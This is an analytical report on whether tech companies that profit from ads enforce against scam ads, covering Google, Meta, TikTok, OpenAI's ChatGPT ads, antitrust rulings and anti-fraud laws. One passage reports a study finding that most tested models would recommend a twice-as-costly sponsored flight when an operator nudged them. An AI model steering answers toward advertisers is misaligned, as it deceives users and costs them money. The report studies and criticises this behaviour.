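The available evidence suggests that Google polices scam ads better than Meta does. If owning both an AI model and the channels that profit from it were the main cause of weak enforcement, Google should do worse, because it has a large cloud business and a phone app store in addition to its model and advertising, and Meta has no comparable cloud business or app store.

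### Google, Meta and TikTok

In April 2025, an internal Meta review of online communities where fraudsters discuss their trade found that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google's. The review didn't include reasons, according to Reuters. Propellerfish, Meta's consultants on China, similarly reported that would-be abusers saw Meta's enforcement as inconsistent, that TikTok was "stricter", and that Google required thorough identity checks. Other platforms also sell ads in China through agencies, so relying on agencies doesn't explain Meta's worse reputation.

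These judgments are more credible because Meta had little reason to flatter its rivals in private. Both are still impressions rather than measurements of how many scam ads each company ran. TikTok's reputation also fits poorly with a theory based on ownership, because its parent at the time, ByteDance, develops AI models too.

The clearest difference is in advertiser verification, an identity check advertisers must pass before their ads run. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90 percent of them. Meta said that 70 percent of its revenue came from advertisers it considered verified, up from 55 percent of advertising revenue in 2024.

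These percentages measure different things. Suppose one advertiser spends $910 and nine others spend $10 each. A platform that verifies only the biggest has verified 10 percent of its advertisers, but that 10 percent brings in 91 percent of its revenue. Meta offers verification to some large advertisers, so it has probably verified well under 70 percent of its advertisers, and the gap between the companies is probably wider than it looks.

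Meta asked a firm that verifies advertisers for Google what the same service would cost. The firm quoted at least $20 per advertiser, which Meta's staff considered too much, according to one document. Meta says it turned the firm down because the firm's process took too long. Google also earns money from suspicious advertisers, but it paid for the checks.

There is evidence against Google too. Anyone can search Meta's ad library for phrases such as "guaranteed profit", but this is not easy in Google's library, so outsiders may miss more of the scam ads on Google. In Hong Kong, the two companies signed a voluntary anti-scam charter after Meta coordinated with Google to present what a Meta document called a "united front". Regulators there relaxed rules that would have forced financial advertisers to verify their identity. Google says it joined voluntarily because it thought the charter would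 help customers.

Google also sells ads on other companies' websites, so it can earn money from an abusive or machine-written site that it doesn't host. *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too* (Macpherson, 2026) attributes disinformation, among other harms, to Google's control of advertising technology. This is a campaigner's broad charge, and it does not establish how much Google earns from such sites.

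In Google's favor, PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the company suspended more than 700,000 advertiser accounts in 2024 over scams that used AI to impersonate public figures. Reports of these scams fell by 90 percent. Meta's reported fall of more than 50 percent covers all scam ads, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

Judging by the Tech Transparency Project's April tests, Google does no better than Apple at keeping nudify apps out of its store. The two companies' results were almost the same even though Google owns a far larger advertising business.

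TikTok's record is also mixed. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit that used test accounts posing as minors and adults, found that undisclosed, personalised advertising reached minors. A company can be strict with fraudulent advertisers but lax about creators who hide that they are being paid.

Singapore's police reported in February 2024 that more than 90 percent of the city's social media fraud victims had encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram. But that figure includes scams in free posts and messages, and it partly reflects how many people use those sites.

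Even perfect data would prove little with so few companies. Of the seven developers compared earlier, five own a social network or video site and two, OpenAI and Anthropic, do not. Suppose researchers ranked all seven by how well they enforce their rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places. Even if ownership made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 21. The two companies also differ from the other five in age, size and kind of customer, any of which could explain the result.

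### Leadership, law and detection

Changes within one company are more informative because much else stays the same. X cut back its moderation after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, but xAI did not acquire X until March 2025. The merger therefore cannot have caused the earlier cuts, and the change of leadership fits their timing much better. The two explanations are hard to separate after Musk founded xAI in 2023, because he controlled both companies even before they merged.

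Meta also changed course on advertiser verification while its holdings stayed the same, as it did when it disbanded its special team for China. In November 2024, Meta's policy staff proposed a goal of verifying all advertisers worldwide and planned to announce it in the first half of 2025. They postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. The only explanation given in one document was that the leadership had changed its mind.

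Ownership could still matter in such cases. If every possible policy costs the company revenue, a leader who wants to be strict has to overcome that objection each time, while one who doesn't can do nothing. The conflict of interest would make lax enforcement more likely but would not guarantee it.

Weak law cannot easily explain why Google and Meta differ in the United States, since Section 230 protects both, but it might explain why both tolerate more fraud than they would if they had to pay for it.

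Part of the gap may exist because scam ads are harder to detect on Facebook. Google shows a search ad in response to words somebody has just typed, so it can compare the ad with what the person wanted. An ad on Facebook appears while people are reading about their friends, which probably suits a fraudster whose victims were not looking for an investment. But Meta causes some of the difficulty itself. An advertiser needs little more than an account with a name and birthdate, and if Meta bans him he can open another.

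### Could market power be the cause?

A company whose users have no alternative can let its service get worse without losing them. American courts have recently examined whether Google and Meta could do this. The courts ruled on competition and prices, not on whether either company blocked enough scams or AI misuse. Their rulings are still useful because the judges saw internal studies and heard sworn testimony.

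In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. He restated in a later *Memorandum Opinion* that Google had kept its monopolies in general search and search text ads through exclusive distribution agreements. By 2020 almost 90 percent of American searches went through Google. *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that one of Google's own studies found it could make search worse without losing revenue. Google also admitted that it changed its product without worrying that users might leave.

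This affects the enforcement threshold because a fraudulent account costs the company money partly by driving users away. In the earlier example, a company earned 95 from each account and lost 100 on each fraudulent one. Suppose 40 of that 100 came from users who left. If most of those users stayed because they had nowhere else to go, and the 40 fell to 10, the total loss would be 70. That is less than the 95 the company earns from each account, so the company would never block anybody.

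The study Mehta cited was about search quality, though, and did not test whether Google could show more scams without losing revenue. Users who tolerate slightly worse results may still leave Google after losing their savings to a scam, or they may blame only the fraudster.

Market power also doesn't explain the difference between Google and Meta well. Google, which a court found to have a monopoly in search, seems to be stricter with scammers than Meta, which another court found has no monopoly.

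Mehta's September 2025 remedies let Google keep its Chrome browser and Android phone software, but bar it from including search in exclusive contracts and require it to share some data with competitors. Parts of the ruling are under appeal, according to the encyclopedia article *United States v. Google LLC (2020)*. If the remedies make it easier to leave Google, it could lose more users through poor enforcement. But Madio and Quinn found that competition can also loosen moderation, so more rivals would not necessarily improve enforcement.

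### Google on both sides of the ad auction

The conflict of interest in the case over Google's advertising technology is much closer to the one in scam advertising. When someone opens a news site, software called a publisher ad server offers the empty ad space for sale. An exchange auctions the space, and buying tools bid on behalf of advertisers. Google owns a leading product at each stage. Google is rather like an estate agent who represents both the seller and the buyer of a house and also runs the auction.

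In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegal monopolies in this business and had unlawfully tied its exchange to its publisher server. Montoya (2026) writes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* that Google also used dozens of policies to favour itself. One of them, "Last Look", let Google's exchange see the best rival offer before bidding. Suppose a rival offers $2.00 for an ad space and an advertiser on Google's exchange would pay up to $3.00. Without knowing the rival's offer, the exchange might bid $2.60 to be safe. With a last look it can bid $2.01 and still win, so the publisher gets 59 cents less.

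The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell the exchange and the publisher server. On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema refused to order the sale. Her order set a 30-day deadline for a final judgment (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*).

Google instead has to change its conduct for six years, though the governments had asked for fifteen. Its publisher server must work with rival exchanges on the same terms as its own, and its main buying tool may not favour its own exchange unless that serves the advertiser's goals. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will check that Google complies. The order does not require DV360, the tool that big advertisers use, to share data or work with rivals' products.

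Brinkema thought a break-up would be too complex, and objected that the governments had not found a buyer. She also thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway. Montoya criticises her for playing down evidence that whenever Google dropped one unfair policy, it came up with another. In Brinkema's view, courts do not order break-ups to ensure that a monopolist has no incentive to break the law again. In Khan's older examples of structural separation, lawmakers applied nearly the opposite principle, banning arrangements because of the incentive they created.

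European regulators have taken a position closer to Khan's. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission considered that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct.

The case is good evidence that a company that runs an auction may bend the rules in its own favour. It is much weaker evidence about fraud, because the victims were publishers and advertisers who received or paid the wrong price. Selling the exchange would not have removed the conflict over scams, because the new owner would still earn a fee on every ad, including the fraudulent ones. The monitor may be the more useful precedent for safety, if courts give somebody similar access to decisions about suspected fraudsters.

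### What the judge decided about Meta

In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly. The FTC had argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and the small network MeWe. In his *Memorandum Opinion*, Boasberg wrote that the distinction between social networking and social media no longer held. According to A&O Shearman's *Meta “Holds No Monopoly” And Defeats FTC Antitrust Lawsuit*, he put at least TikTok and YouTube in the same market as Facebook and Instagram, partly because people moved a substantial amount of their time from one app to another during outages and in an experiment with random payments to users.

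The FTC also argued that Meta had made its apps worse by showing more ads, which would raise the "quality-adjusted price" of a free service. Boasberg disagreed, writing that the effect of ads depends on "their quality and relevance" as well as their number, as MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Antitrust Suit Over Instagram, WhatsApp Acquisitions* reports. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, he accepted evidence that Meta could show more ads because quality had improved. He also did not treat high profits as proof of monopoly, since good advertising technology might explain them.

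To win its case against Meta, the FTC had to prove that the company has monopoly power now, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*. Proving that Meta had such power when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp was not enough. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a lack of competition shaped Meta's habits years ago.

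Meta could not fairly use this ruling as proof that its ads are safe. An app can improve for most people while doing serious harm to a few. If 999 users each gain $10 from better features and one loses $5,000 to a scam, the average gain is about $5 per user. Personalised advertising can produce this pattern because it shows more scams to people who click on them.

The ruling weakens the argument that Meta tolerates fraud because its users have no alternative. If they can easily spend their time on TikTok or YouTube instead, and Meta still earned billions from scam ads, then either users do not leave over scams or the revenue makes up for the loss of those who do.

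### Advertising arrives in ChatGPT

OpenAI offers a rare chance to observe a developer before and after it adds a source of revenue. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* that OpenAI announced ads on 16 January 2026, two days after Google said it had no current plans for them in its Gemini app. OpenAI's ads began to appear on 9 February for adults in the United States who used the free version of ChatGPT or Go, the cheapest subscription.

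In *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of its launch announcement, OpenAI says that ads pay for free access, do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and are labeled and shown separately from them. It says advertisers cannot read chats, but OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and may use past chats to choose them. Users who don't want ads can pay for a higher tier or accept fewer free messages.

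The rules have loosened since then, as the changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) records.

| Month in 2026 | What OpenAI's rules provided |
| --- | --- |
| February | No ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health or politics |
| April | OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default beside medical, legal and financial advice, but still kept them out of sensitive conversations |
| July | A list of health and finance products that approved US advertisers may promote |
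| August | Licensed professionals in the US may advertise legal services |
| September | OpenAI may refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |

A cautious company would also start with narrow rules and widen them as it learned, so the loosening is weak evidence that revenue has corrupted OpenAI's judgment. But Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in August the launch announcement still included the rule that ads could not appear near regulated topics, months after OpenAI had relaxed it. People who relied on the announcement misunderstood what they had agreed to.

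The September change brings back Khan's original worry because OpenAI can now reject ads for coming from a rival, which does not make anyone safer.

OpenAI's written ad rules are strict on scams. They ban promises of guaranteed financial returns, tools for making nudes, and ads that link straight to a messaging chat, a common route into investment fraud. They also bar any ad that OpenAI's systems cannot review. Meta, by contrast, let flagged ads from its big Chinese agencies run before their review was finished.

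OpenAI's rules also keep ads out of conversations in which someone asks for help with fraud or hacking. If OpenAI follows this rule, it earns no ad revenue from those requests, so ads give it no direct reason to tolerate them. Ads give it more reason to tolerate unhealthy conversations that look innocent, such as those of a lonely user who chats all night. The rules also exclude ads from chats that show emotional dependence, but OpenAI's software has to recognise the dependence first.

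Little information is available on how these rules are enforced. OpenAI describes how it rejects ads and suspends advertisers, but gives no numbers. DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services, found no widespread accounts of fraudulent ads in ChatGPT and noted that OpenAI seemed to approve relatively few advertisers. BestMediaInfo reported that the early programme required advertisers to spend at least $200,000, which would keep out most small fraudsters even without detection software.

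That protection is shrinking. Relevant Audience's *OpenAI publishes ad-credit policies* cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that the number of US advertisers rose from 298 in April to 820 in late July. Facebook's scam problem involves far more advertisers.

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the first detailed audit of ads in ChatGPT, by Emma Lurie and colleagues. They ran more than 127,000 conversations from 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised. Accounts with lower simulated incomes were more likely to receive ads. The odds fell by 2 percent for each extra $1,000 of income, so an account with $20,000 more had odds about a third lower. The researchers could not explain why, though differences in what the accounts talked about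 might be responsible.

An audit of this size could easily miss fraud. If somebody checked 191 randomly chosen advertisers and found every one honest, as many as 13 of the 820 (1.6 percent) could still be fraudsters.

Critics worry more about where the incentives lead than about the first ads. OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned two days after the ads launched and argued in the New York Times that the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes. She described ChatGPT as holding an "archive of human candor", according to *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?*, an anonymous website. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users cannot check whether training has tilted an answer toward an advertiser. It recommends regular independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who improve the ads and those who align the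 model (make it serve people's interests).

The technical part of this worry is reasonable. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts that Wu and colleagues tested 23 leading models and found that most would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much if the operator gently nudged them to. OpenAI says it gives no such nudge, and the audit found that none of the ads appeared inside the answers. But the experiment suggests that users are relying on the company's restraint, because most models would follow such a nudge.

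OpenAI's finances make that restraint harder. Its advertising revenue reportedly reached an annual rate of about $100 million within six weeks. According to the NYU center, internal documents had projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, more than 100 times that amount. OpenAI would need to sell far more advertising to reduce the loss substantially.

In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said few users dismissed ads, but it did not publish the measurements. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* found that 83 percent of 409 users of AI answer services would keep using free versions with ads. Users who accept ads might also be slow to stop using ChatGPT over bad ones.

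OpenAI still acts against some criminals. Its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. Another OpenAI account describes scammers who asked the model to check proposed ads against a social network's published rules. They wanted to advertise elsewhere, so banning them cost OpenAI no advertising revenue. OpenAI will face a harder test when a large advertiser in ChatGPT turns out to be dishonest.

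### How a study could isolate ownership

Researchers could test whether a company favours harmful ads made with its own AI. They would ask Meta's and Google's ad-writing tools to produce versions of the same fake scams, submit every version to both companies, and withdraw any approved ad before the public saw it. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Company reviewing the ads | Approves ads from Meta's tool | Approves ads from Google's tool |
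| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 60% | 50% |
| Google | 40% | 45% |

On average, the companies approve 52.5 percent of ads from their own tools and 45 percent of ads from the other company's. Both averages give each company and each tool equal weight, so the 7.5-point difference cannot arise just because Meta is more lenient overall or because one tool writes more plausible ads. Differences between the companies in leadership, law and market power largely cancel out for the same reason.

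A tool might still write ads that happen to suit its owner's rules. To check this, the researchers could submit each ad to the owner twice with identical wording, once through the tool and once typed by hand. If the owner approved more of the ads submitted through its tool, the wording could not be the reason.

They should also submit honest ads, because they can't tell from scams alone whether a company has become less willing to block scams or worse at detecting them. If the company approves more of both than before, it has probably raised its enforcement threshold. If it approves more scams but fewer honest ads, its detection has probably got worse.

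ChatGPT could also be used to test what happens when a developer starts to earn money from ads. OpenAI introduced ads first in the United States, then planned pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and later in five more countries. Researchers could have sent the same harmful requests from each group of countries before and after ads arrived. If refusals fell from 90 to 87 percent where ads began and stayed at 90 percent elsewhere, ads would be a plausible cause. Detecting a change that small would take about 3,300 independent requests per group in each period, or more than 13,000 in all.

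However, OpenAI may use the same safeguards everywhere. Ads could then weaken them in every country at once, and a comparison between countries would not show the effect. A second comparison, with Claude, would help because *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to keep it free of ads. Neither comparison is perfect, because both companies keep releasing new models for reasons unrelated to ads.

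In the most direct experiment, a company would pick a random half of suspicious accounts and hide the advertiser's spending from everyone who decides whether to block them. If staff blocked more big spenders when they could not see the spending, revenue must have been influencing their decisions. This would measure the conflict of interest, but it would not show whether owning an AI model makes the influence worse. Outsiders cannot run the experiment without the company's cooperation, unless a court gives the job to a monitor like the one Rhode Island wants for Meta.

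## Which rules have changed what companies do

Taiwan's change to its law on scam advertising comes close to a natural experiment, because Meta owned the same businesses before and after. Meta's staff recorded what they expected the law to cost and what happened to the blocked ads.

### Taiwan's fines

In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan ordered social media platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but still didn't satisfy the regulators, according to documents in the Reuters series on the Pulitzer Prizes website. A wider law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, followed in July 2024. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that the law put online advertising platforms under the supervision of the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Platforms now had to verify all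 their advertisers, and regulators told Meta that every unverified scam ad would cost it $180,000.

Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, so leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. By its own estimate, about 18 percent of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, had broken its rules against false advertising or banned products. At $180,000 per ad, the fines for 1,900 unverified scam ads a year would have equaled that revenue. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion elsewhere whatever it did, but it could reduce Taiwan's fines by blocking more ads.

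The fines Meta paid were small, so it evidently changed its conduct because it feared larger ones. The first, in May 2025, was NT$1 million (about $33,000) for twice failing to disclose who was behind an ad and who had funded it, according to Taipei Times (2025). A second fine of NT$15 million followed, according to Campaign Asia's *Meta hit with second fine in Taiwan over Facebook ad transparency issues*. The ministry put the total for 2025 at about $590,000 for four violations, less than 0.2 percent of the $342 million.

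### How much did verification achieve?

Taiwan's ministry says that stricter regulation cut investment-scam ads by 96 percent and ads impersonating people by 94 percent in a year. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by at most 29 percent.

One reason for the gap is that, alongside verification, Taiwan built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms, worked with companies to detect scams, and opened a website where people could report them. The website received more than a million reports, which led to over 500,000 scam ads and messages being removed, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud*. If Taiwan began with 1,000 investment-scam ads and verification removed 290, the other measures would have had to remove 670 of the remaining 710 to produce a 96 percent fall.

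The ministry also counted only two kinds of scam ad, while Meta counted scam ads in general. If those two kinds made up 30 percent of all scam ads and fell by 95 percent, while the rest stayed the same, scam ads as a whole would fall by 28.5 percent. Both figures could then be right even if verification caused the entire decline.

Verifying advertisers doesn't stop every scam, because some fraudsters are willing to identify themselves or can fake an identity. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If that compares total amounts, those who had submitted their details still produced a third of the bad ads. Identity checks on advertisers also don't affect scams that don't use ads. Meta estimated in December 2024 that its users faced 22 billion of these a day in posts, messages and fake profiles,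 compared with 15 billion scam ads. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs now also wants platforms to warn users about risky private messages and friend requests.

Fewer scam ads should mean that people lose less money, and Taiwan's police figures mostly support this. Reported fraud cases were 43 percent lower in July 2026 than in August 2024, and losses were 71 percent lower, according to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site. But comparing two months can mislead. TVBS News reported that losses surged between March and May 2025, even though the number of cases had fallen earlier that year. The police figures also include telephone fraud, which advertiser verification would hardly affect.

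Many fraudsters are still trying to run scam ads in Taiwan. KOCPC reports that Meta removed more than 3.1 million there from January to mid-July 2026, or about 480,000 a month. Meta's total of more than 10 million since March 2024 implies an average of about 310,000 a month before 2026. Meta may now be catching a larger share of the ads.

### Where the blocked ads went

An advertiser can aim one Meta campaign at several countries. When Meta blocks the ads in Taiwan, its system shows them more often in the other countries. According to a March 2025 document, the revenue "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and the harm would move there too.

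Suppose a fraudster splits a $900 ad budget evenly between Taiwan, Japan and Canada. After Taiwan blocks him, Meta can shift his Taiwan budget to the other two countries, so that $450 is spent in each. His ads in Taiwan fall by 100 percent, but Meta still earns $900 and he may find as many victims as before. The 29 percent fall is therefore a poor guide to how much the rules reduced scam ads worldwide. Meta also recovered much of the revenue it lost in Taiwan and Singapore.

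Jeff Horwitz of Reuters ran test ads promising returns of 10 percent a week. Meta did not let him advertise in Taiwan or Singapore, where advertisers must verify their identity, but it showed the ads to people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

Meta's staff concluded in briefing notes for Mark Zuckerberg that verification would only move scams to other countries unless the company enforced it globally. Reuters could not establish whether he saw the notes. They also warned that regulators in the newly affected countries would probably crack down too. If they do, each new law will leave fraudsters fewer countries to move to, and an EU-wide rule would remove 27 at once.

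### Why Meta has not verified everyone

Meta could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks, according to its documents. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8 percent of revenue. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that is as much as $7.9 billion a year. Some of the loss would come from honest businesses that failed to submit their documents. A Meta executive said that "real scams" might have brought in 3 to 4 percent of revenue in 2024, according to The Media Leader.

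Managers also worried that if Meta verified every advertiser, businesses might stop paying for Verified for Business, a subscription that gives a company a badge for up to $349.99 a month.

The documents describe Meta's policy as "reactive only", meaning it would verify all advertisers only where lawmakers required it. A "playbook" set out how to delay such laws. About a year before a government was likely to act, Meta would promise a voluntary scheme and ask for time for it to work. Six months later, it would verify only new and risky advertisers. If the government still required it to verify all advertisers, Meta would ask for an extension.

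Meta developed part of this approach in Japan, where it feared in 2024 that a verification law would pass. It ran a campaign against scam ads and cleaned up its ad library in the way described earlier. Staff soon reported finding fewer than 100 scam ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not require verification. The government may have had other reasons for not requiring it, and the ministry responsible declined to comment.

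Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that the company tries to stall regulation and said verification is "not a silver bullet". He said staff check the library because fewer scam ads there mean fewer on the platform. That inference holds only if staff search the library at random.

Meta has since gone beyond a purely reactive policy. In March 2026, it promised that verified advertisers would bring in 90 percent of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 percent (Meta, 2026). The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as a "local ice cream shop". Asked why the target was not 100 percent, Meta told The Record that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach".

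This is a real change, but Meta could meet its revenue target and still leave many small or new advertisers unchecked. In 2022 it found that 70 percent of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products. The tenth of revenue outside that target would be about $20 billion at 2025 levels, more than the $16 billion Meta had projected from ads for scams and banned goods in 2024. In November 2026 Sezen Yeşil, a Meta policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan, said that the company had verified half of its advertisers, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026).

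Meta has added checks on advertisers country by country. Its *Verification and transparency requirements for advertisers targeting users in India* (2025) required advertisers of securities and investments to provide their registration with India's markets regulator or verify themselves another way. Meta added checks in Thailand in October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis*, which noted that Meta gave no figures on how well verification was working.

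In August 2026 Poland's digital ministry asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million over scam ads. A few days later, Meta announced mandatory checks for financial advertisers in Poland, according to iMagazine's *Wniosek o miliardową karę i nagły zwrot* (2026). Meta said the checks were part of its global plan, and it had announced the 90 percent target five months earlier. The request may still have brought the checks to Poland sooner.

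Meta and the Polish authorities also disagree about how well Meta was handling scam ads before. Meta reported that user complaints about scam ads in Poland had fallen by 83 percent in two years. When Poland's national cybersecurity team reported obvious scams to Meta as a test, Meta refused to remove 86.8 percent of them. Both figures could be accurate, because users may stop complaining when Meta refuses to remove the ads they report.

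The European Commission could eventually settle the matter for the whole EU, since it suggested verification to Meta as one remedy in December 2026. A Meta spokesperson replied that verification is among the tools the company already uses, according to Oman Observer's *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026).

### Making platforms share the losses

Verification laws specify what a platform must check. Other laws require companies to pay when people lose money, but let the companies decide how to prevent those losses.

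The EU's reform of payment services, which negotiators agreed on in November 2025, is the clearest attempt to apply this to platforms. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* describes a regulation that mainly covers banks and other payment firms but sometimes extends to online platforms. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it must compensate banks that refund the defrauded customers, according to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough*. PYMNTS calls this the first provision of its kind and says it goes beyond the Digital Services Act.

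The reform was nearly law by early December 2026. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that EU governments approved it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. A parliamentary committee backed it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026). Most of the rules apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so platforms are unlikely to owe anything before late 2028.

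Even then, platforms may not owe much for scam ads. The new right to a refund covers customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. The Portugal Brief points out that it does not cover someone who pays a fake investment adviser. Fake investments are among the most common scams in Meta's ads, and if the bank refunds nothing, it has nothing to recover from the platform.

Platforms also become liable only once they know about the content. Suppose an ad leads to €100,000 of refunded losses before anybody reports it and another €20,000 between the report and the ad's removal. The platform would presumably owe only the €20,000. This gives it a reason to act on reports quickly, but little reason to look for scams itself.

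Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to refund most people whom fraudsters persuade to send money, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Banks can delay a suspicious payment but can't take down the ad that led to it. Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025) describes calls for social media companies to share the cost, and the difficulty of setting a fair share for a company that enabled a fraud without committing it. It also reports that Britain's legal duties on fraudulent advertising may not apply until 2027. The government's March 2026 fraud strategy would give technology companies more responsibility, but The Record reports that critics found few firm obligations in it.

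Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, makes banks and phone companies pay for some phishing losses if they neglect specific duties. It doesn't cover social networks, which Singapore regulates through direct orders instead. In September 2025 it ordered Meta to do more against impersonation on Facebook or face a fine of up to S$1 million, about two minutes of Meta's revenue. Singapore later asked Meta for a formal explanation of its handling of scams and said it would broaden its verification rules.

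Australia passed a more ambitious law in February 2025. Its Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps against scams. Companies that fail to do so can face penalties of more than A$50 million, and victims can seek compensation from them. But the duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it, so passing the law did not immediately change what platforms had to do.

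So far, none of these laws appears to have made a social network compensate many scam victims. Some direct evidence from Taiwan supports verification, but the case for shifting losses onto platforms still depends mainly on economic models such as Hua and Spier's.

### The EU's ban on nudify services

An amendment to the EU's AI Act bans AI nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, too recently to have had measurable effects.

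The Act's prohibitions concern placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so they apply more clearly to the maker of a nudify service than to a company that sells it advertising or hosts its website. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's existing prohibitions is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That would matter to a large developer whose own chatbot undresses people in images, as Grok did, but it may not deter the hidden owners of small nudify websites. For those sites, the ban may have more effect by giving app stores and cloud hosts a clear legal reason to close an account, although somebody still has to notice the account first.

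### Separation, supervision and forfeiture

Several other remedies try to change who decides, who checks or who keeps the money. The table sets them beside the rules already discussed.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertiser verification | The platform does not know who is paying | The checks, and honest advertisers who drop out |
| Sharing victims' losses | Other people bear the cost of lax enforcement | Honest advertisers whom a cautious platform blocks |
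| Structural separation | The same owner earns from both stages | Lost efficiencies and shared information |
| Internal firewall | Sales staff influence enforcement | Slower decisions, and monitoring from outside |
| Outside audit | Outsiders cannot see how the company decides | Auditors' fees and access to private data |
| Forfeiture | The company keeps money from fraudsters | Disputes over which accounts were fraudulent |

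The rules for American accounting firms offer a precedent for separation. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. Critics said Andersen had been too lenient because it wanted to keep the consulting fees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, though they could still sell these services to other companies.

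The evidence on whether such consulting had corrupted audits is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more of these services. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors who earned more from such services were no less willing to warn that a client might fail.

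Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) tested the new law's premise more directly in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* by comparing companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that did not. Buying financial-systems design or internal auditing from the auditor, two services the law banned, had no consistent link with corrections. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditor, which the law still allowed, had to correct their accounts less often. The auditor may have learned something useful from the tax work, as a platform might from running a chatbot.

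The ban also left a larger conflict in place, because companies still pay the firms that audit them. Advertisers would likewise still pay Facebook if Meta gave up its AI models, so the ban is a weak precedent for breaking up companies such as Meta to reduce scam ads.

An internal firewall costs less than separation. Meta could forbid its enforcement staff to consult the advertising-growth team and hide each account's spending from them. In 2003, a settlement of about $1.4 billion required American investment banks to put a similar barrier between their research analysts and the bankers who wanted favourable reports on clients. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan et al., 2009) found that analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares. However, these analysts were still reluctant to issue negative reports,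 and recommendations became less informative overall. A firewall can evidently reduce a bias without removing it, and it wouldn't stop a chief executive from limiting how much revenue the company may lose through enforcement.

Sarbanes-Oxley also created a public body, the PCAOB, to inspect auditors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the American inspectors in and some in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to report weaknesses and to warn that a client might fail. This is better evidence for supervision than the earlier studies are for separation, although countries that admit inspectors may also differ in other ways from those that don't.

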